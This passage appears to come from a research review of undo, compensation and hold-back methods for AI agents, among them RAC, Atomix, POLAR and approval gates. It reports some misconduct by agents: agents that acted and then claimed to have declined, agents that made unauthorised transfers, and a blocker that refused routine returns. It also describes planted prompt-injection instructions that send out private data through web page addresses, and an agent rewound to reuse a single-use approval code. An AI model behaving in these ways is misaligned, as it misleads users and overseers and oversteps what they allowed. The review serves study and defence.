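A developer can explain these points in the tool's written description or build them into the request format, but the agent's software then has to interpret them separately for each tool. Some services may also have protections they don't declare, such as discarding duplicate payment requests. An agent that relies on the hints can't take advantage of those protections.

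There is also little research on recovery. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieving the information that agents keep between tasks, 200 deal with storing it, and only 27 offer any rollback. The survey team searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so rollback is probably even rarer in the wider literature. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information became corrupted, or what resources it took.

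## Experiments on undoing an agent's actions afterwards

Some researchers have tested recovery by letting an agent act and then trying to reverse what it did. Most of these tests used simulated bookings, text games or small files, where the recovery software could reach almost everything the agent had changed.

### Checking results instead of plans

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, proposed that people check what an agent has done instead of what it plans to do, because looking at the outcome is often easier than predicting what a program will do by reading it. They accepted that the process may matter more than the outcome for something like an audit report. Checking afterwards is safe only if people can reverse a bad result or the possible damage is small. GoEx, their software for running actions that a language model proposes, therefore offered both an undo feature and limits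 on damage.

For databases, GoEx has two kinds of undo:

- With reversal, the model writes a second command that should cancel the first. Other people can keep using the database in the meantime, but the second command may be wrong.
- With versioning, the database keeps the transaction open until the user accepts the result or rolls it back. This undo is reliable, but it slows the database down and other users may have to wait.

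GoEx offers the same choice for files, using Git, a program that stores successive versions of them.

GoEx can also test a reversal before anyone relies on it. The model writes a miniature version of the database, and GoEx runs the command and its reverse on it in isolation and shows the user the outcome. The same model writes both commands and the test database, so one misunderstanding could cause errors in all three.

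For outside services, GoEx keeps a list of actions and their reverses. If an action is not on the list, the model suggests a reverse and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, but even one mistake is unacceptable if it deletes the only copy of something. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the list themselves and restrict the agent to the actions on it.

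Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. GoEx limits the damage from these by giving the agent passwords only for services that the user's request mentions. For example, an agent asked to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank. This would not help in the paper's opening example, in which an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, because the assistant needs the email account to do its job.

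Patil and colleagues reported no measurements of how well GoEx worked. It is now mainly of historical interest, as an early design in which agents act first and people review their actions afterwards.

### Reversing a failed repair or booking

STRATUS, a system by Chen and colleagues, applies undo to the repair of cloud services. According to *POLAR*, STRATUS treats each repair attempt as a limited transaction and keeps a stack of the actions taken. A score for the severity of the fault determines whether the attempt stands. If it does not, a component called the Undo Agent reverses the actions, starting with the latest.

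Suppose a shop's website is failing for 5% of visitors. The agent redirects some traffic and then lowers a memory limit, and failures rise to 20%. The Undo Agent would restore the memory limit, then the traffic settings, and the agent could try something else. A bad repair would leave the site no worse than before, but undoing it would not recover the sale to a shopper who met an error during the attempt and bought elsewhere.

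Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) does something similar for agents that book, order and pay. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built it as an addition to existing agent software. It works as follows:

1. RAC records each tool call in a log, with its inputs and its result.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, RAC asks a language model to suggest another tool.
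4. If that fails too, RAC rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for each completed call, latest first.
5. RAC tells the agent what failed and what it has undone.

The last step matters because the agent may still have work to do. For example, an agent might change a customer's flight but be unable to change the hotel. RAC then restores the old flight and reports this, so the next agent in the sequence can see that it should not charge a change fee.

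RAC relies on pairs of tools in which one compensates for the other. Developers can supply these pairs, but in most of the experiments a language model worked them out. The team added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost model. SagaLLM, an earlier system, uses a language model to plan the whole task in advance, including the compensations.

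| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with written advice on recovery | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down briefly | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task is the clearest test of undo because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC recorded 15 compensations on it, although two per run would have been enough. When Perera and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three runs. They attribute such declines to the model making things up. Across both models, RAC succeeded in two of six attempts, which is better than any of the alternatives, but six attempts are too few to establish a rate.

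The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because its published code did not run properly, and the RAC team modified it after its developers did not reply. In one extra test without limits on planning, SagaLLM kept making new plans after errors that its current plan did not cover, and it carried out some 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it aborted.

The success rates also need careful reading, because on a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent could succeed by handing the customer over to a person, as long as it left nothing half-done. SagaLLM had a 100% success rate on the telecoms tasks but completed only 2% of them. RAC's success and completion rates were both 99%, though it took nearly twice as long.

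If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would block harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen, because no tool can "unprint" the text. But RAC would also assume this about an email tool and skip the email during a rollback. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unrecognised tool as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but does not hide the actions that most need attention.

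RAC's tests contained no effect of this kind. The bookings were simulated, the tool sets included tools for cancelling them, and no outside party acted on a booking before RAC withdrew it.

### Going back with the lessons learned

An agent that returns to an earlier point may repeat a mistake if it forgets what went wrong. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system that restores the agent's surroundings and recent history but keeps a separate memory of lessons.

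The system saves a snapshot before each action. From time to time, or when the agent asks, a language model reviews the work and decides whether to continue. If the work has stalled, the model identifies the stretch where things probably went wrong and picks the latest snapshot that avoids the problem. Before restoring it, the system writes down what the failed attempt revealed.

The instructions require each lesson to state the condition under which it applies. Suppose an agent in a text game tries to open a locked chest before finding the key. If it recorded only that the chest does not open, it might never try the chest on its next attempt, even if it had the key. The lesson has to say that the chest does not open without the key.

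Yu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text game in which agents carry out school science experiments. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Language model | Lessons only | Restoration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

Using both parts together worked best with every model, although the lead with the smallest model was only about three tasks. Restoring an earlier state did not always help. An older rollback method, GA-Rollback, averaged 48% with DeepSeek-V3 across three sets of tasks, compared with 63% for an ordinary agent with no recovery method. GA-Rollback went back about three times per ScienceWorld task, while the new system went back about once.

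These scores measure how often agents finished their tasks, not how much damage was undone. Two of the three task sets were text games, which the software could restore by restarting and replaying the earlier moves. The third involved web research and local files, and the software deleted or restored any files the agent had changed. Yu and colleagues state that restoring a snapshot can't retract an email the agent has already sent, and none of their tests involved sending one.

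### Rollback after someone else has made changes

In all the tests so far, nobody else was using the restored system. Waghmare and Sufi added a second person's changes, made after the agent's mistake and before the recovery. Their tests of files used four small texts and three ways of recovering:

- restoring the whole file from a snapshot;
- restoring the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent did;
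- a three-way merge, which compares three versions of the file and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

The following notice shows the difference. The agent wrongly moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and a colleague then adds a reminder to the last line. Blank lines separate the three lines in the file.

| Line | Before the agent | After the agent | After the colleague | Whole snapshot | Three-way merge |
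|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meeting on Tuesday | Meeting on Thursday | Meeting on Thursday | Meeting on Tuesday | Meeting on Tuesday |
| 2 | Room 4 | Room 4 | Room 4 | Room 4 | Room 4 |
| 3 | Bring a laptop | Bring a laptop | Bring a laptop and a pass | Bring a laptop | Bring a laptop and a pass |

The merge works through the lines as follows:

- Line 1 is the same after the agent and after the colleague, so only the agent changed it. The merge puts back "Tuesday".
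- Nobody changed line 2, so it stays as it is.
- Line 3 is the same before and after the agent, so only the colleague changed it. The merge keeps the pass.

Restoring the snapshot also corrects the day, but it deletes the reminder about the pass.

If the colleague had instead changed line 1 to "Meeting on Thursday at 2 pm", the merge couldn't determine whether to keep the 2 pm start when moving the meeting back to Tuesday. It would leave the file unchanged, and a person would have to decide.

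The results were the same in all four texts. Restoring the whole file always erased the later edit. The merge always kept a later edit in a separate paragraph, and deferred when both edits were on the same line. The second method deferred whenever there was any later edit. Deferring protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in the file until someone corrects it.

A merge compares text without regard to its meaning. If the colleague had written "Bring Thursday's figures" on line 3, the merge would have kept that line and moved the meeting back to Tuesday. Someone would still have to spot that the notice no longer made sense.

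### Git and databases

Waghmare and Sufi ran similar tests on Git and on SQLite, a small database program. They tried 16 situations, each with two texts, and got identical results when they repeated the whole set.

In Git, a commit is a saved version of a project. The usual command for undoing the latest commit worked in ordinary cases, but when a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work survived. Checking first whether the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this error, because the undo was deferred if it wasn't.

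The same command also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two branches. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. The tool registry had classed this commit tool as restorable, and the result shows that the label needs a condition.

In SQLite, the agent created a table, and the obvious way to undo this was to delete the table. If someone had added a row in the meantime, that row was lost too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared it with the snapshot would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

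The database's own rollback command could not undo a change to an existing value, because the tool committed each change before it replied and left no open transaction to cancel. Saving the old value made a safer undo possible. If an agent has changed a price from £10 to £12, the undo command can be "set the price to £10 if it is still £12". This restored the old value when nobody else had changed it since, and it kept a later change to another row. When someone had changed the same value again, say to £15, the condition failed and the later value stayed.

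All these later changes happened before the recovery began. The experiments did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change while the recovery is running, which could easily happen in a busy office.

### Closed browser tabs

An agent that works through a web browser can lose a person's unfinished writing by closing a tab. Waghmare and Sufi tested three browsers to see whether drafts came back. Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, gave the same results.

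| How the page handled the draft | Reopen the closed tab: Chromium and Firefox | Reopen the closed tab: Safari | Open the address again: all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Full draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Text box, saved in the browser after every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box, saved only after the first change | Full draft | Early version | Early version |
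| Editor with formatting, not saved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox lost unsaved text in a plain text box, even though the same text had survived when only the tab was closed and reopened.

The agent makes the same tool call in every row of the table, but the draft may come back in full, in part or not at all, so no single label for "close tab" can be right for every row. The registry lists the action as hard to recover, which is a reasonable guess if the agent doesn't know how the page stores its text. The results do not show that Safari is a worse browser, because the Safari tests used different settings and a different method of control.

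### A payment the agent no longer remembers

Restoring an agent can also cause new damage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how an agent could pay the same person twice:

1. The agent's software saves a snapshot.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and pays Bob $500.
3. It then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
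4. The software restores the snapshot. The agent no longer has any record of the payment.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number and pays Bob $500 again.

The bank would have rejected a second request with the same reference number, but it accepts this one because the number is new. Each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records. This is an example of the output commit problem, made worse because a language model may not repeat its request exactly.

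Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent from a snapshot makes it repeat a payment, using a simulated bank and the coding tool Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored snapshot and in none of the ten without one. The trials show that restoring the agent caused the second payment, but they covered one model in a situation designed to produce the error, so they don't show how often it happens in practice. The team also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of repeated or leftover effects for all of them. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding an agent does not undo its effects on outside systems.

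An employee could exploit the same weakness deliberately. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use code for the job. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data with the same code. In the tests, this worked both times when the service checked only that the code was genuine. It failed every time when the service kept a list of used codes, so the service's owner can prevent this abuse without changing the agent.

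To prevent repeated payments, Zheng and colleagues propose a log of irreversible calls that a rollback does not change. After a restoration, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier reply instead of making a second payment. If the amount or the recipient differed, the system would block the call until someone confirmed that it was new.

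The team has not built this system. If the user did want to pay Bob another $500, the comparison could wrongly treat the second payment as a repeat. A simpler precaution would be to choose the reference number before saving the snapshot, so that the restored agent still had it, but this would work only for payments that the software had predicted.

The problem also affects systems that keep an agent's lessons. The memory that Yu and colleagues designed lists what earlier attempts achieved but treats those achievements as undone by the rollback. That is correct for a text game but would be wrong for a bank payment, because Bob would still have the money. An agent's memory would need to separate what the software restored from what is still in effect elsewhere.

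*Planarian* (2026) saves and restores both local and remote state, and tells agents what it has restored. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal rules for how an agent should continue after an interruption, checks five frameworks against them and provides a repair.

### What the tests leave out

These experiments are good evidence that software can restore files, databases and simulated bookings when it has a saved copy or a working cancellation tool. They also show that simple checks can protect later work, at least when changes happen one at a time. They don't measure how often undoing succeeds in real deployments, because the researchers chose situations to examine particular weaknesses.

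None of the recovery tests included a person or company that reacted to the agent's action before the undo. A test of phantom compensation would need one, such as a simulated supplier that orders steel as soon as it receives an offer. Researchers could then withdraw the offer and count the effects that remained. *UndoBench* (2026) partly fills this gap with 36 office workflows and 36 faults that occur at different moments, such as a payment that goes through although its confirmation never arrives.

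Researchers also have no agreed definition of a "recovered" agent, according to *Always-On Agents*, which suggests borrowing measures from database engineering. Two of these are the recovery point (how much recent work is lost) and the recovery time (how long restoration takes). Neither would count harm done while the records were missing, as when PocketOS's rental firms could not find their customers' bookings.

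## Experiments on holding actions back until they are checked

Nobody needs to undo an action that has not been released. A company that keeps a job offer as a draft can correct the address before the wrong applicant sees it. Researchers have built systems that delay AI agents' actions in this way and have tested them, again mostly in simulations.

### Drafts, holds and escrow

The simplest method is staging, as when an agent leaves an email as a draft. Another example is a dry run, which reports what an action would do without doing it. Before deleting old customer records, an agent could count how many match. If the count is 40,000 instead of the expected 40, the agent can stop. But the count may be out of date by the time the deletion runs if someone has added records in between.

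A hold also reserves something with an outside service. The usual pattern has three parts:

1. Try: the agent asks each service to reserve what it needs until a deadline.
2. Confirm: if every service agrees, the agent confirms all the reservations.
3. Cancel: if any service refuses, the agent cancels the other reservations or lets them lapse.

The traveller with a €1,500 budget could have held both the flight and the hotel, seen that they came to €1,600, and released both without paying. Holds need a deadline because an agent may crash and never send the cancellation. But if the airline confirms and the hotel's deadline then passes before the agent's next message arrives, the traveller has a flight and no room.

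Escrow is an arrangement for two sides that don't trust each other. A buyer pays an escrow company, the seller sends the goods, and the company pays the seller once the buyer has accepted them. If the goods never arrive, the company returns the money, so the buyer doesn't have to recover it from the seller. Both sides must agree to this beforehand, and someone must decide whether the conditions have been met. The DAO's 27-day waiting period accidentally gave its investors similar protection.

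### Escrow inside a database

In databases, escrow lets many transactions change the same total at once, such as a bank balance or a stock of identical tickets, and involves no third party. Patrick O'Neil described the technique in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986). It sets aside the amount each transaction needs, whereas ordinary locks would make each transaction wait for the one before it to finish.

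Suppose an account holds £100 and may not fall below zero.

| Event | Balance | Reserved | Free to reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Transaction A reserves £30 | £100 | £30 | £70 |
| Transaction B reserves £40 | £100 | £70 | £30 |
| Transaction C asks for £50 and has to wait | £100 | £70 | £30 |
| A aborts | £100 | £40 | £60 |
| B commits | £60 | £0 | £60 |
| C asks again and reserves £50 | £60 | £50 | £10 |

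When C first requests £50, the account still holds £100, but in the worst case A and B both commit and only £30 remains. The database therefore can't guarantee the £50, though it would have granted a request for £20. It doesn't count an unfinished deposit towards the free amount, because the deposit might abort.

Undoing A only requires releasing its £30, which does not affect B. The method works because pounds are interchangeable. It would not help two agents that both want seat 12A. One of them would need a hold on that particular seat.

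### How Atomix decides when to act

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) combined several of these techniques in Atomix, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter that specifies which records the tool touches, what kind of effect it has and how to reverse that effect, if possible. Atomix treats the main kinds of effect as follows.

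| Kind of effect | Example | When the tool runs | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Reserving a hotel room | At once | Atomix cancels the reservation |
| Bufferable | Changing a local file | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | When the transaction commits | Atomix discards the request |

An optional fourth kind covers services that recognise a repeated request, as some payment services do.

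A transaction here is a group of steps that should stand or fall together, such as everything needed to book one trip. Atomix commits it when four conditions hold:

- The software that runs the agent has sealed the transaction, so neither the agent nor its tools can add anything more.
- Every earlier transaction that touches the same records has finished.
- Nothing that the transaction read has changed since.
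- The transaction passes any extra check that the developer has installed.

For the second condition, Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each record. Transaction *T* can commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every record *r* that *T* touches

where *e*(*T*) is its number. The frontier of a record reaches a given number only when every lower-numbered transaction that uses the record has finished. Suppose the trip is transaction 7, and transaction 5 is still changing the same hotel reservation. The frontier for that reservation can't pass 5, so the trip waits. An unfinished transaction about somebody else's car would not delay it.

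In the paper's example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the three reservations immediately and passes the real replies to the agent. It withholds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If everything succeeds, Atomix commits the transaction and sends the email. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. The traveller may still owe the hotel a cancellation fee, which Atomix reports to the operator as unresolved.

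The hotel sees the reservation immediately and might turn another guest away because of it. If Atomix then cancels the reservation, that guest has already gone elsewhere. Phantom compensation therefore remains possible for every effect that Atomix treats as reversible.

### The email test

To test holding back irreversible actions, Mohammadi and colleagues ran a task that ended with a message to a real mail server. In 500 trials, one of five events should have stopped the message: a failed tool, an abandoned alternative plan, out-of-date information, a veto by a final check or a timeout. Each event occurred in 100 trials. In another 500 trials, the message was valid and should have gone out.

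| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 | Lines of code per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 17 |
| Try, confirm, cancel | 0 | About 50 |
| Locks, a write-ahead log and rollback | 0 | About 30 |
| Returning to a snapshot and repeating the work | 200 | Not applicable |
| Saga with compensations | 400 | About 30 |
| No protection | 500 | Not reported |

Every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything. The saga did badly because it acts first and compensates later, and a sent email cannot be unsent. Restoring a snapshot failed when the repeated work sent the message again.

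Two rival methods, try-confirm-cancel and one that uses locks and a log, also stopped every invalid message. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix takes less work to use because it needs less code for each tool. But its core program is longer, at about 500 lines compared with 115 for try-confirm-cancel and 168 for locks and a log. In total, Atomix needs less code than try-confirm-cancel with 12 or more tools, but less than locks and a log only with 26 or more. The prototype had 20 adapters, which falls between those two thresholds. Line counts are also a poor guide to how hard the code is to get right.

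The result covers only messages that Atomix classified before they were sent. If an email service sent a message before the adapter could record it, Atomix could at best report it afterwards.

### Recovery when tools fail

A second test measured how well agents completed tasks when tools failed. The language model GPT-4.1 handled simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. At the highest setting, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a lost reply. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicate or half-finished effects.

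| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% faults (30 tasks) | 30% faults (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Returning to a snapshot and repeating the work | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Atomix and the snapshot method did about equally well at the highest fault rate, succeeding on 17 and 16 tasks. They differed much more in the email test and in a simulation where several agents changed the same orders and sent confirmations while tools failed. At the 30% fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs in that simulation had no conflicting changes, duplicates or wrongly sent confirmations, compared with 25% for the snapshot method. Three other methods did about as well as Atomix in the simulation. An agent that restores a snapshot and repeats its work may finish tasks as often as one using Atomix but still send customers messages that it shouldn't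 have sent.

The samples are small. Atomix apparently did better with some faults than with none, probably because of the choice of tasks and chance. The range of 0 to 7% for the other methods applies only to the shop. On simulated websites with the same fault rate, the method with locks and a log scored 48% and Atomix 57%. On desktop computer tasks, they scored 32% and 37%.

Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately set high fault rates, which aren't estimates of how often real tools fail. They also wrote their own versions of the methods they compared against, so the results don't rank commercial products.

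### What a wrong label does

Atomix can withhold an email only if its adapter says that sending one is irreversible. When the team gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. In a separate set of tests, with 200 trials for each kind of error, the consequences depended on what the adapter got wrong:

- If it listed too many records, nothing leaked, although transactions could wait unnecessarily.
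- If it listed too few, 66 trials ended with conflicting changes.
- If it gave the wrong kind of effect, 17 irreversible effects escaped.
- If it omitted a compensation, 35 effects escaped, with an alert to the operator.

A cautious developer can therefore list more records than necessary, though this makes the system somewhat slower. The other errors are harder to guard against, and Sufi's review of tool ratings showed how uncertain such judgements can be.

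An action can be correctly labelled and still be wrong. Atomix committed all 22 transactions in a test of requests that were technically valid but wrong in content, and none of them once the team had added a content check. The misdirected job offer would also pass through Atomix unless somebody had written a check that compared the address with the successful applicant's name.

### Blocking calls with no way back

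*POLAR*, published in October 2026, blocks a tool call if it can't find a good enough way to reverse the call. Like the penalties in reinforcement learning, it discourages steps that can't be reversed, but it works on one call at a time and needs no training.

A person first lists which tools can undo which others, and at what loss. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, *POLAR* searches this list for a sequence of reversing steps, starting with the latest action. It blocks the call if the weakest step in the sequence scores below 0.80. If the weight is 1, *POLAR* allows a cancellation that loses 20% of the value but blocks one that loses 25%. It never carries out the reversing sequence, so a good score shows only that the list contains one.

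*POLAR* was tested with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had done best without *POLAR* got worse. In the shop, five of the six got worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. *POLAR* blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times. Customers often want returns and exchanges, and the shop can't undo a completed return by itself.

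Even the gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with *POLAR*'s search for a way to undo changes. One variant allowed only exact inverses, and since the airline's list contained none, *POLAR* blocked almost every change. Qwen3-8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A weak agent that makes many bad changes may do better by making fewer. The experiment also can't show how much damage *POLAR* prevented, because the scores measure completed tasks and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

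### Replaying an approval gate

An approval gate requires a person's approval for an action instead of refusing it outright. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often such a gate would require approval by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read, such as to send private data to a certain address.

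The attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. They compared three rules.

| Rule | Attack actions it would have stopped for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask on the basis of reading or writing | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask by reversibility class, with a rule about earlier reading | 29 | 1,904 |

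The third rule is Waghmare and Sufi's own gate. Once an agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could carry data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page counts, because an agent can put private data in the address it requests.

Catching all 11 additional actions depended on this treatment of web pages. When Waghmare and Sufi counted visits to web pages as ordinary reading, their gate caught 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The replay is therefore evidence for watching what agents send out while they appear to be reading, but it doesn't show that five classes of reversibility work better than a distinction between reading and writing.

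The classes did not reduce interruptions either. Both rules would have triggered about 1.57 approval requests per harmless run. The runs were recordings, so nobody answered the requests, and the counts include calls that an agent might never have made after a refusal.

### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

An agent that could recognise when to stop might not need an outside gate. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and should refuse or ask a question on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as missing information or two conflicting records.

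Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. An agent that always acted, or always refused, would have scored zero. On average, the models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it was only a request for information.

The agent went ahead and then claimed to have declined in 115 runs, 2.6% of those in which it should have held back. A user who read only the final message in such a run would believe that the agent had not acted. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Two others acknowledged that a tool for verifying payments was missing and made unauthorised transfers of $500 anyway.

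Liu and colleagues also looked at tasks in which the reason to stop appeared only after work had begun. In 74% of the failures, the agent had received the relevant information from a tool and carried on, so prompting such an agent to look up more facts would not be enough. Software that held the cancellation until the agent had a new seat would have protected the customer whether or not the agent noticed the contradiction.

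The tested models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But within some families of models, newer versions had become better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

### The costs of waiting

Atomix adds less than a hundredth of a millisecond to each step, so almost all the delay comes from waiting for earlier work to finish. In one test, a frontier was deliberately kept from advancing, and all 200 transactions that depended on it stayed blocked. One agent that hangs could therefore hold up every other agent using the same records until a time limit expires. Releasing actions too soon is worse. When the frontier advanced before earlier work had finished, all 200 transactions committed in the wrong order.

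A person who has to approve an action may take hours, by which time the price or stock level may have changed. The agent then has to check again, or the approval will be based on outdated facts. Holds also affect other people. If an agent holds a room in each of five hotels while it decides between them, nobody else can book those rooms.

Frequent requests encourage people to approve by habit. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, the agent completed its task in 770 harmless runs, and their gate would have interrupted 651 of these (85%) at least once. Someone who sees that many requests, nearly all for legitimate actions, has little reason to read the next one closely. Experienced users of coding agents already tend to switch to automatic approval. The replay can't show how many of the 29 attack actions a tired user would have approved.

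Fewer requests would help, but in the table of rules, asking only about severe actions cut interruptions by more than 40% and missed 20 of the 29 attack actions. An organisation could instead have a person approve a group of actions together, such as all the bookings for a trip, after the agent has staged them. The person would then see the total cost and the final message at the same time.

Some tasks can't wait for a check. In a negotiation, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, the agent has to make an offer before it can learn the supplier's reaction. It can limit the commitment by making the offer subject to contract or giving it an expiry date. The supplier will still know what the buyer was prepared to pay, which could weaken the buyer's position in the next round.

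### Tentative writes by outside services

Atomix can withhold a request, but once it sends one, the outside service decides whether the effect is final. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027), which appeared in October 2026 ahead of journal publication, proposes changing those services. It argues that most services were built for people, who make few requests and usually mean them. Agents try several approaches at once and abandon many of them.

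They propose five features:

- A service accepts an identifier for the agent's whole task, passes it on to any other service it calls, and can reverse everything done under that identifier.
- Changes are tentative by default and take effect only when the agent confirms them, or else the service provides a way to compensate for them.
- An agent can make a change conditional on facts it has read, such as "book this room if the price is still €700".
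- Every operation states whether it only reads, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it is reversible, and names the operation that reverses it.
- Agents can work on cheap private copies of the service's data and merge their changes later, with any conflicts made visible.

With the second feature, an agent that set up the wrong servers or started the wrong payment could let the request lapse. Mraz and colleagues point out that software that supervises agents can currently do little about such a mistake except try to compensate for it. Their experiments used four programming tasks to study what goes wrong when several agents change the same code, and did not test the idea of letting requests lapse.

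Airlines, payment companies, cloud hosts and other services would each have to rebuild part of their systems, and the developers of agent software would have to send the identifiers and confirmations. One company could start with its own service, but reversing a whole task would require every service in the chain to take part, because a payment company that honours a cancellation can't recover money that a supplier outside the scheme has already spent.

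These companies would bear the costs of holds that mostly benefit agents' users. An airline can't sell a seat that an agent has tentatively booked, and a merchant faces the same uncertainty about demand that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicted for reversible orders. Charging a small fee for each hold would discourage agents from reserving more than they need, but cancelling would no longer be free.

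Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a tentative change should last. Agents' tasks can run for minutes or hours. A booking that lapses after ten minutes may be gone before the agent has arranged the rest of the trip. If it lasts a day, the service may hold a room or some money all that time for a task that failed in the first minute. A mail provider would face a different problem, since it could keep a message tentative only by not showing it to the recipient.
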